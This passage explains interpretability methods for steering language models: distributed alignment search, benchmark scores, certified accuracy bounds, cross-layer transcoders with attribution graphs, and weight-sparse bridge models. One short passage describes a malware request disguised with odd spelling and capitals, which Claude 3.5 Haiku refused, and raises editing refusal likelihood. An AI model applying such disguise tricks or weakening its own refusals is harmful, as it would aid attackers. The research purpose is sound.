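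In a first layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one coordinate per variable, 0.97 with two, and 1.00 with eight, at which point the two variables together take up the whole layer. A search through groups of unrotated neurons reached at most 0.60. The score also depended on the algorithm. One whose only variable stored the identity of the first object never scored above 0.55, close to chance. All these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used for training, so they show that a good rotation exists but are weaker evidence that it works on new inputs.

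A second experiment used BERT, an early language model, which the team had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contained a negation and another for whether the first word implied the second. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, using 256 coordinates for each variable. However, a further rotation split the coordinates for "the first word implies the second" into a part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT seems to store the two words there and compare them later. Copying these coordinates to change a yes into a no therefore probably copies the pair of words rather than the result of comparing them.

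*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of coordinates per variable, and trying every number is impractical for a layer with 4,096 activations. The paper introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number. During training, each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source. The weights gradually sharpen until each coordinate is either swapped or left alone. In successful runs, a variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

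Alpaca's task was to say yes if a price lay between two limits and no otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. The team wrote four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly but have different internal variables:

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
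| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| the pair of limits, as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

An IIA of 0.70 is only 0.10 above the baseline set by random, untrained rotations. The two algorithms that compare the price with a limit score much higher. Alpaca therefore seems to make such comparisons internally, although the results are not enough to identify one algorithm.

Wu and colleagues also tested the rotations outside the setting in which they had learned them. They trained one rotation on prompts with the limits 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with the limits 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.95, as high as Alpaca's own accuracy on those prompts. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These tests matter more for steering than the main scores do, because an edit has to work on whatever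 users type. They are also a safeguard, because rotations fitted to an untrained network fell to 0% on them.

### Results on a common benchmark

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own tasks and algorithms. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), tests every method on the same tasks and algorithms. One of its two tracks uses IIA to score how well each method finds an algorithm's variables in a language model.

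One variable is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Suppose the base is 13 + 25, which has no carry, and the source is 18 + 14, which has one. Swapping the source's carry into the base should change the answer from 38 to 48. Other variables are the country, continent and language of a city. For multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the right answer and the letter that the model outputs.

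Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list the benchmark's original scores alongside those from a later open competition. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1, a model with eight billion parameters. Each figure is the average IIA over layers, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Country of a city | Carried 1 | Position of the right answer |
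|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| selected neurons | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| selected principal components | 48 (54) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) |
| selected sparse autoencoder features | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| all activations at the site | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step (competition) | 70 (79) | 53 (65) | – |
| DAS with an added small network (competition) | 70 (78) | – | 81 (94) |

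Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. Like sparse autoencoder features, they are *unsupervised*, because researchers find them without using the algorithm, but these rows are not entirely unsupervised because the algorithm helps select which features to swap. DAS still does better in all three columns, and it beats sparse autoencoder features by 16 percentage points for the carried 1. *MIB* concludes that supervised methods find better features, and that sparse autoencoders do no better than ordinary neurons. This is a reason to doubt that a dictionary of named features will contain the variable somebody wants to steer.

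Supervised methods do not always do better. On the carried 1 in Gemma-2, a two-billion-parameter model, DAS averaged 31% and sparse autoencoder features averaged 32%, and no method got above 44% even in its best layer. Gemma-2 may add numbers without a separate variable for the carry, or it may have one that every method missed. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed search never proves a structure is absent, because the network may represent it in a highly non-linear way or use an algorithm nobody thought to test.

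One team entered this track of the competition, with two methods that added non-linear steps to DAS during training. They raised the average for the country of a city from 58% to 70%. Only one of the methods was entered for the carried 1, and it made no difference there. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear map that is flexible enough can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and ask for further checks. The simpler method is less open to this objection and did about as well as the more flexible one.

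Even the best of these scores are modest if the goal is dependable control. A score of 65% in the best layer found means that the network's answer differs from the algorithm's after about one in three swaps of the carried 1.

### How far to trust a measured accuracy

Outside tiny examples, there are too many pairs of inputs to try them all, so a measured IIA is an estimate from a sample. It has a margin of error, and it applies to the kinds of inputs and swaps in that sample.

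Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to calculate that margin. The researcher first declares which inputs and swaps the claim is about and how likely each one is, then draws a random sample of *n* swaps from them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true IIA is within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the measured one. This is Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the errors are spread. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the margin is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 swaps and 19 for 50. The benchmark's multiple-choice test sets have only 50 questions each. Its scores average over several sets of swaps, so this is not their exact margin, but small differences between methods on that task probably mean little.

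The formula assumes that the researcher fixed *n* in advance. In practice, people check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which makes a lucky streak more likely to end up in the paper. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are ranges that hold simultaneously throughout the experiment. One can build such a sequence from Hoeffding's inequality by giving each look at the data a small share of the total error probability, but the resulting ranges are wide.

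A second kind of confidence sequence is based on betting. For each possible value of the true error rate, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. So we can rule out a value once the money grows twentyfold. The remaining values form a 95% range. This range narrows quickly when nearly all swaps give the same result, as they do for a good state map.

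The main test used a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. The replacement models were pruned or compressed versions of the network rather than human-written algorithms, but they were scored with the same IIA, and the statistics apply to both. Each trial took two images and swapped each retained unit with probability *p*.

The best of these replacement models kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most. With *p* at 0.1, its estimated IIA was 0.990. Certifying that the true value was at least 0.90 took 64 trials with the betting method and 1,141 with Hoeffding's. Certifying at least 0.95 took 252 trials with the betting method and 6,888 with Hoeffding's. Raising *p* to 0.5, which changed only how many units each edit swapped, lowered the same model's estimated IIA to 0.689, with a margin of 0.046. At that setting, none of the 12 replacement models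 tested could be shown to reach 0.90.

A certificate for mild edits therefore offers little assurance about severe ones, so the declared swaps should match the planned steering. For the small network at the start of this section, that means sampling only the swaps that turn False into True, which would lower the misleading 94% to 50%.

It may help to look for failures by sampling more swaps of the kinds that have gone wrong. A plain average would then understate the IIA, so Asiaee weights each result by the swap's intended probability divided by its actual sampling probability. This sampling is better for finding failures than for certifying good replacement models. In the digit experiment, it roughly doubled the number of trials for the best model, from 64 to 131.

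Choosing the best of many results also inflates a score. Wu and colleagues report the highest IIA over many layers and words, and the bracketed figures in the benchmark table are the highest over layers. One simple correction for *K* candidates is to allow each an error probability of only δ/*K*, which widens every range. Another is to choose the site and rotation on one set of swaps and measure the IIA on a different set.

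The bound applies only to the estimate. A perfect experiment with a million swaps could show that the two models agree 99% of the time on those kinds of swaps, but it could not show that the algorithm is the right description of the network.

### Writing a new value into the network

To steer with this kind of alignment, a person chooses a new value for one of the algorithm's variables and writes it into the matching rotated coordinates. For example, if Alpaca is given limits of 1.30 and 8.55 and a price of 9.50, the correct answer is no because the price is above the upper limit. Setting "below the upper limit" to true in the algorithm changes the algorithm's answer to yes.

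To make this edit, one first runs Alpaca on a price within the limits, such as 3.50, and records the rotated coordinates for that variable. One then runs Alpaca on 9.50, rotates the activations at the same site, replaces those coordinates with the recorded ones, rotates back, and lets the run continue. The other rotated coordinates keep their values, so the rotation determines what the edit leaves unchanged. At one of the best sites, the IIA for this algorithm was 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation, so one would expect such edits to work often but not always.

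The person still has to choose a source. A price of 3.50 and a price of 8.50 both make the variable true, but the recorded coordinates may differ, perhaps because they also reflect how far the price is from the limit. A high IIA suggests that most sources will work. Storing an average of the coordinates over many sources would make the edit a fixed setting that needs no source at run time. But the average may be a value that no input produces, and the swaps did not test it. In BERT, where the coordinates seem to hold a pair of words, the average could be a blend of many words that corresponds to neither yes nor no. Anyone using a stored value should therefore measure the agreement again, using that value instead of the swaps.

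## Does a replacement model built from sparse features respond to edits as the original does?

Writing an algorithm by hand requires guessing what the network computes. Researchers can avoid the guess by training sparse components to imitate parts of the network, then looking at what each learned feature responds to. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and measured how closely the replacement and the original still agree after an edit.

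### One transcoder for all the layers

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a running list of activations called the *residual stream*. Each layer has two parts that read this list and add to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) uses many neurons to process the information at a single token.

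An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. A *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT, imitates all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature values at that layer are

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU( *E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ) )

where *E*(ℓ) is the encoder, a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The CLT then estimates the MLP's output by adding up what the features at this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

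*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

Each *D* is a decoder, another table of learned weights. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared differences between *ŷ*(ℓ) and the MLP's real output *y*(ℓ) over all layers. The sparsity loss is

λ × the sum over all features *i* of tanh( *c* × ‖*D*ᵢ‖ × *a*ᵢ )

where ‖*D*ᵢ‖ is the length of all of feature *i*'s decoder weights taken as one list. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so this loss is roughly a count of the active features. λ sets how much sparsity matters, and *c* sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

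The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives a result that is easier to read because its features can write to many layers. In one example, an 18-layer model must complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". Separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another, which the CLT collapsed into a few features in layer 1. But if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" over several layers, an edit halfway along the chain could interrupt it, and the CLT would not show this.

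### Half of the next tokens

To build a full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues swapped every MLP output for the estimate from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and let attention run as usual. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still gives this figure.

The prompts were harder than average. The team randomly sampled short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. They kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed tokens that almost any model would get right, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%.

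Errors also build up from layer to layer. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the full replacement its later features read activations that its earlier features have distorted.

### An exact match on one prompt

For most of their work, Ameisen and colleagues used a *local replacement model*, which they built separately for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded three things: its attention patterns, the numbers by which it divides activations to keep them in a normal range, and the CLT's error at each layer,

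*e*(ℓ) = *y*(ℓ) − *ŷ*(ℓ)

The local replacement model reuses the recorded attention patterns and divisors, and adds *e*(ℓ) to each estimate as a constant. All of its activations and outputs then match the original's exactly on that prompt.

This match is no evidence about edits, because the error terms would produce it for any transcoder, however bad. Suppose one component of the original computes *x*², and *x* is 3 on this prompt. The table compares three possible replacements for it, each with the error term that makes it exact:

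| Component | Error term | Output when *x* = 3 | Output after an edit to *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, *x*² | none | 9 | 16 |
| 5*x* | −6 | 9 | 14 |
| −5*x* | 24 | 9 | 4 |
| always 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

All three are perfect until someone edits *x*. The last has learned nothing, and its error term supplies the whole output.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simpler function that closely matches a complicated one near a chosen point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison fits if the transcoder is good. A first-order Taylor approximation of *x*² at 3 is 6*x* − 9, which has the right value and slope at 3 and gives 15 when *x* is 4, close to the true value of 16. The replacement model's error term guarantees only the right value, so the slope depends on what the transcoder learned. If it learned −5*x*, the error term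 would still correct the value at 3, but even a tiny edit would move the output the wrong way.

The team recognised this limit and tested separately for what they call *mechanistic faithfulness*, which is the same idea as interventional faithfulness.

### Predicting an edit from an attribution graph

Once the attention patterns and divisors are constant, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple multiplication. An *attribution graph* shows these effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

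*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*

where *a*ₛ is the value of *s* and *w* is the weight connecting them. The value of *t*, before its threshold, is the sum of all the arrows that point to it.

One can therefore use the graph to predict the effect of an edit. If a "Dallas" feature has the value 2 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 1.5, the arrow contributes 3 to "Texas". Turning "Dallas" off should lower "Texas" by 3, and setting "Dallas" to −2 should lower "Texas" by 6. Effects that pass through several features take more work to predict, because each feature has to cross its own threshold.

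The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group features with similar roles.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. If the path through "Texas" matters in Haiku itself, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features should change the answer to Sacramento.

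### Making the edit in the original model

To test this prediction, someone has to lift the edit. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so there is no single place to change it. Adding its decoder weights at every layer could count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*:

1. Run the original model on the unedited prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
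2. Choose a new value for the feature and a range of layers in which to apply it.
3. At each layer in the range, change the recorded MLP output by the difference that the new value makes to what the feature writes there.
4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these altered values and the attention patterns at their recorded values. The MLPs after the range respond freely.

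The choice of range affects the result, because a range that is too short misses part of what the feature writes, and one that is too long overwrites the later steps that the edit was supposed to influence. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several end points and reported the one with the largest effect. In the terms used earlier, they chose among several lifts after seeing what each one did.

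When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. They also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some similar swaps needed stronger edits, and in those cases the new features did not represent a U.S. state.

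Part of this agreement was guaranteed in advance. With attention held constant, the direct effect of one feature on another inside the edited range has to match the graph, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. So the weakening of "Texas" may not have tested anything, but the change to "Sacramento" did, because it depended on how later parts of Haiku responded. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as their most important evidence.

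The graph is less reliable for predicting how strong an edit must be. Turning a feature off was often not enough to change the output, so the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its usual value. In one acronym example, suppressing a "say _A" feature at its normal strength had only a minor effect on the output, but suppressing it at five times that strength had a clear effect.

An addition problem shows that an edit can succeed and still have a somewhat unpredictable result. Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

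These examples were also chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How well predicted and actual effects agree

Ameisen and colleagues turned off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the later features in the original model changed. They applied each edit at the feature's own layer and the next two. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The comparison ignored whether each effect was positive or negative. The result is good evidence that the graph can be used to identify the features that matter, but it does not show that the graph predicts the size or direction of an effect.

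Another test is closer to the commuting square. The team made the same edit in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how much each model's activations changed from its unedited run at every later layer. They tried adding random directions, adding the directions the features are most sensitive to, and changing a feature at an earlier layer, which they consider the most realistic.

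One layer after the edit, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. If this is relative to the squared size of the actual change, as is usual, most of the error comes from the difference in direction, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even when the predicted change has the best possible size. For the largest CLT, the similarity one layer after the edit ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where the edit was made.

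The disagreement grows considerably over further layers. The direction gets gradually less accurate, while the errors in size can become large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the constant divisors cause the errors in size. In the original model, an edit that enlarges the activations also enlarges the number the model divides them by, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it doesn't dampen the effect in this way.

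This is a serious problem for steering, because people usually want to predict the output, which comes after the last layer. The prediction is more trustworthy for edits near the output than for edits many layers before it, and for weak edits than for strong ones. The two models agree by construction when the edit has zero strength, and the squared error depends on the edit's strength.

Larger CLTs matched the original model's next token more often, but their responses to edits were less accurate in size and showed signs of being slightly less accurate in direction. Someone who chose between CLTs by comparing unedited outputs could therefore pick the one that predicts the effects of edits less accurately.

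Using a separate transcoder for each layer did not help much either. The similarity in direction was about the same as for CLTs. The squared error was lower one layer after the edit, but for the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over the following layers.

The case studies look better than these figures partly because they test coarser predictions. They usually edit a whole group of features at the most effective layer, then check whether other groups become more or less active. The graph also makes predictions about every feature at every layer, and many of those seem to be wrong.

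### What the constant parts hide

In all these tests, Ameisen and colleagues also kept the original model's attention patterns constant. In actual steering, an edit can change what the model attends to, and the local replacement model cannot reproduce this change.

In one of the researchers' examples, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku picks B. The graph attributes this to a feature that responds to the text just after "(B", which doesn't explain how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The explanation lies in the attention patterns, because holding them constant also holds the answer constant. The researchers also found three features that respond to the correct option. Activating these features on option C makes Haiku answer C. Someone who planned this edit in the local replacement model would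 probably conclude that it has no effect, because attention there stays on B.

The error terms represent computation that the original model performs but the CLT misses. An edit can change that computation in the original, but the local replacement model holds the error terms fixed, so in the graph they have outgoing arrows and no incoming ones.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with a *replacement score*, the share of the graph's paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that run through features rather than error terms. In one example, the score was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for separate transcoders, so even with the CLT, 39% of the influence came through error terms. Error terms can make up much more of the graph when the text is unusual. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes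 on the disguised words were error terms. The graph didn't show what had led to the refusal, so it wouldn't help in planning an edit to make refusals more or less likely.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, which may be the ones a person needs. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. Someone who wants Haiku to admit ignorance more often would need the "can't answer" features, but on a question about Michael Jordan they are off and do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing this case with a question about the invented name Michael Batkin, but that only works if one already suspects what is missing.

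### Language, vision and image generation in 2026

More recent measurements cover more kinds of model, though the ones below compare unedited outputs.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested transcoder replacements for language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement for the smallest model predicted the same top next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2025 result from Ameisen and colleagues, who used different models and prompts and deliberately removed easy tokens.

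The paper uses this figure to argue that poor transcoders cannot explain why the smallest model lacked a certain kind of circuit. The figure makes that explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because it only measures agreement on unedited outputs.

In vision, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of ViT-B/32 with transcoders. ViT-B/32 divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Performance stayed close to the original's when only the later layers were replaced, but fell when the replacement covered every layer and every patch. Cross-layer transcoders did about as well as separate transcoders for each layer.

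*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in the image generation model FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, without error terms, and compared the result with the original model on 512 prompts. The two models' pictures had the same overall composition, objects and style, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. Producing similar pictures without error terms is a harder test than producing identical ones with error terms, but it doesn't show that turning off a feature would change both models' pictures in the same way.

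*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which includes a "bridging loss" in training, mixes original and replacement layers in the same run. This mixing is somewhat closer to a test of edits, but this paper, too, compares the outputs without editing any features.

### The right output from a different mechanism

A replacement model can match the original's outputs more closely without giving a better account of its computation. In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that training the whole replacement model further brought its outputs closer to the original's but did not raise the replacement score. They also found that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. There is evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show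 a large table of features for particular combinations of digits. Both methods can give the right sum, but an edit that moves a number smoothly along the helix may have no simple counterpart in the table.

With a network this large, nobody knows the true mechanism for certain. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, therefore used a target so simple that its mechanism is known. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

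|*x*ᵢ| = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one list, *p*, many times in the training data. It had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responded to *p* as a whole and reproduced it in one go. The target network treats each number separately and has nothing that corresponds to this feature.

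The sparsity penalty explains why, because handling *p* properly takes three active features, while the memorised version takes only one. Olah found that whether the extra feature appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty, and it appeared when *p* made up just 5% of the data.

The transcoder's output is right on *p* itself, but it may not be after an edit. Suppose the extra feature has the value ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes it to the first three outputs. On *p* the value is 1. If someone lowers *x*₁ to 0.5, the target network returns 0.5, 1 and 1, but the feature falls to 0.5 and writes 0.5 to all three outputs. Unless other features make up the difference, an edit to one input appears to change three outputs.

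CLTs can also go wrong because a single feature can write to many layers with little extra sparsity loss. Suppose a feature writes to four layers, with a decoder weight vector of length 1 for each. Their combined length is √4, or 2, but tanh never exceeds 1, so the sparsity loss for this feature is at most λ. The loss for four separate features could reach 4λ. Training therefore favours a CLT that computes several steps at once in an early layer, even if the target network computes them one after another.

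*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a small network that computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The network's first layer checks each condition, and the second combines the results. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features had memorised the final answer for each combination of inputs. Changing the result of one check between the two layers could therefore change the network's answer, but the CLT would have no second-layer feature to respond to the change.

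The same researchers found a possible case in the language model Gemma-2. On the text of a common software licence, separate transcoders for each layer revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the model's next word from "sell" to "selling", and a similar edit worked on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the model may indeed have memorised the text. But someone who relied on the CLT to plan an edit would have missed one that worked.

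Olah suggests a remedy called *Jacobian matching*. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes, showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The error terms do not constrain these slopes. In the example with *p*, each of the first three inputs has a slope of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others in the target network, but a slope of 1 to all three outputs through the memorised feature. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for such differences during training. Comparing the full tables would take a lot of computation, but testing a few random directions gives an estimate of the difference.

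In the toy model, matching slopes removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly mixed together. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real network, where features share neurons and many small slopes are only side effects of that sharing. Matching slopes also constrains only small edits, whereas people often steer with large ones.

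## Can the two models be trained so that edits carry over?

Matching slopes is one way to make a replacement model respond to edits more like the target network. Another is to train the replacement model together with a translation between the two networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pairing an ordinary language model with one that has very few connections.

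### A network with few connections

Ordinary language models are *dense*, meaning nearly all their weights are non-zero. If the residual stream has 2,048 channels (the separate numbers in the running list), each MLP neuron has 2,048 weights for reading the stream and another 2,048 for writing to it. Even if a person can guess what the neuron responds to, they would still have to follow thousands of connections to know what it does.

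Gao and colleagues trained *weight-sparse* networks on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of non-zero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

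Spreading one concept across many channels uses up these scarce connections, so training tends to give the concept a small number of places instead.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse network, an early neuron responds to any opening quote, and a second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them, so a person can check every one.

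Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks of this kind and pruned each network to the smallest subcircuit that could still do the task. The subcircuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse network than in a dense one that was equally good at predicting code.

A readable mechanism can also be used to predict mistakes. Another sparse network determines how many brackets to close by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the network should close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. Both the sparse network and dense networks of similar ability made this mistake. The sparse network's mechanism was therefore enough to predict an error in dense networks without any translation between them, although the prediction concerned an unusual input rather than an internal edit.

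Most of a sparse network still has no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where the predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for those places and checked the rule on new text. In their strictest test, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' network had a rule that held up. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse network, 1.5% for its dense counterpart, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another dense model.

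### A translation before every block

To explain a dense network that already exists, Gao and colleagues trained a new sparse network alongside a series of bridges. There is one bridge before each attention block and one before each MLP. If *x*ᵢ is the dense network's list of activations at point *i*, and *z*ᵢ is the sparse network's list at the same point, the bridge has two parts:

*f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ≈ *z*ᵢ
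*g*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) ≈ *x*ᵢ

The encoder *f*ᵢ is a table of weights followed by a step that keeps only the largest results. The decoder *g*ᵢ is just a table of weights. Training adjusts the sparse network and the bridges but leaves the dense network fixed.

The sparse network is trained with the usual next-token prediction loss and three further losses. One is the normalised error of the translations, which is their squared error relative to the size of the activations, summed over all the bridges in both directions.

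The other two losses come from *hybrid runs*, which begin in one network and end in the other. In the first, the dense network runs up to point *i*, *f*ᵢ translates its activations, and the sparse network finishes. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the dense network's usual output and the hybrid run's output. The last loss is the same in the opposite direction, where the sparse network starts, *g*ᵢ translates its activations, and the dense network finishes.

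The hybrid runs matter because a translation with a small normalised error can still change the answer. If later blocks depend heavily on one activation, a slight mistake there may be enough to do this, but the normalised error gives it the same weight as any other mistake of that size.

Ideally, every mixture of dense and sparse blocks would give the right output. Each block can come from either network, so *L* blocks give 2ᴸ mixtures. A four-layer network has eight blocks and 256 mixtures, and an eight-layer network has 65,536 mixtures. Gao and colleagues trained only on the mixtures that cross between the networks once. There are two of these for each bridge, or about 16 for the four-layer network.

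They describe this as a first-order approximation. If each crossing disturbs the output only a little, and the disturbances do not affect one another, the error of a run with several crossings should be close to the sum of the errors each crossing causes on its own. Making each crossing accurate would then make every mixture accurate.

The assumption can fail because a second crossing has to translate activations that the first has already distorted. *ReSAE* (2026) found a similar problem when it replaced the activations at four layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders. The model's predictions were harder to preserve when each layer received already altered activations than when every reconstruction started from the original ones. When starting from the original activations, the paper's modified autoencoders preserved the predictions better than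 ordinary ones, even though they reconstructed the activations less completely. This supports training on outputs as well as on translation error.

A single edit starts in the sparse network, crosses one bridge, and takes effect in the dense network, so training on one crossing is close to what steering requires. Edits at several layers would depend more on the approximation.

### Carrying an edit across

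Gao and colleagues used the bridges to lift an edit of one sparse channel to the dense network. For the quotation-mark task, the procedure is:

1. Prune the sparse network to find the subcircuit for the task. By hand, choose a channel that matters to the task and seems to represent the type of quote.
2. Run the sparse network on a prompt with a double-quoted string and on a matching prompt with a single-quoted string. At each token, subtract the channel's value in the first run from its value in the second.
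3. Multiply each difference by the channel's row in the decoder. The row lists how much each dense activation should change when the channel rises by 1.
4. Rescale the result. The bridges learned to translate the residual stream before a step that normalises its size, but the chosen channel comes after that step.
5. Multiply by a steering strength between 0 and 1, add the result to the dense network's activations at the same point, and let the dense network finish.

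For each token, the edit is

new *x* = *x* + α × *r* × (*c*′ − *c*) × *w*

where α is the strength, *r* is the rescaling factor, *c* and *c*′ are the channel's values on the two prompts, and *w* is its row in the decoder. Suppose the channel is 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single quote, the rescaling factor is 1.5, and the row for three dense activations is (0.3, −0.1, 0). At full strength, the edit adds −4 × 1.5 × (0.3, −0.1, 0), which is (−1.8, 0.6, 0). At half strength, it adds (−0.9, 0.3, 0).

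At full strength, the edit corresponds to an interchange intervention on the sparse channel. But in the dense network, it shifts the existing activations instead of replacing them with translated ones, so anything the sparse network failed to capture remains in place.

The decoder's row also determines which of the many possible lifts to use. Whether that lift is a good choice depends on what the decoder learned.

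### Two edits in a four-layer network

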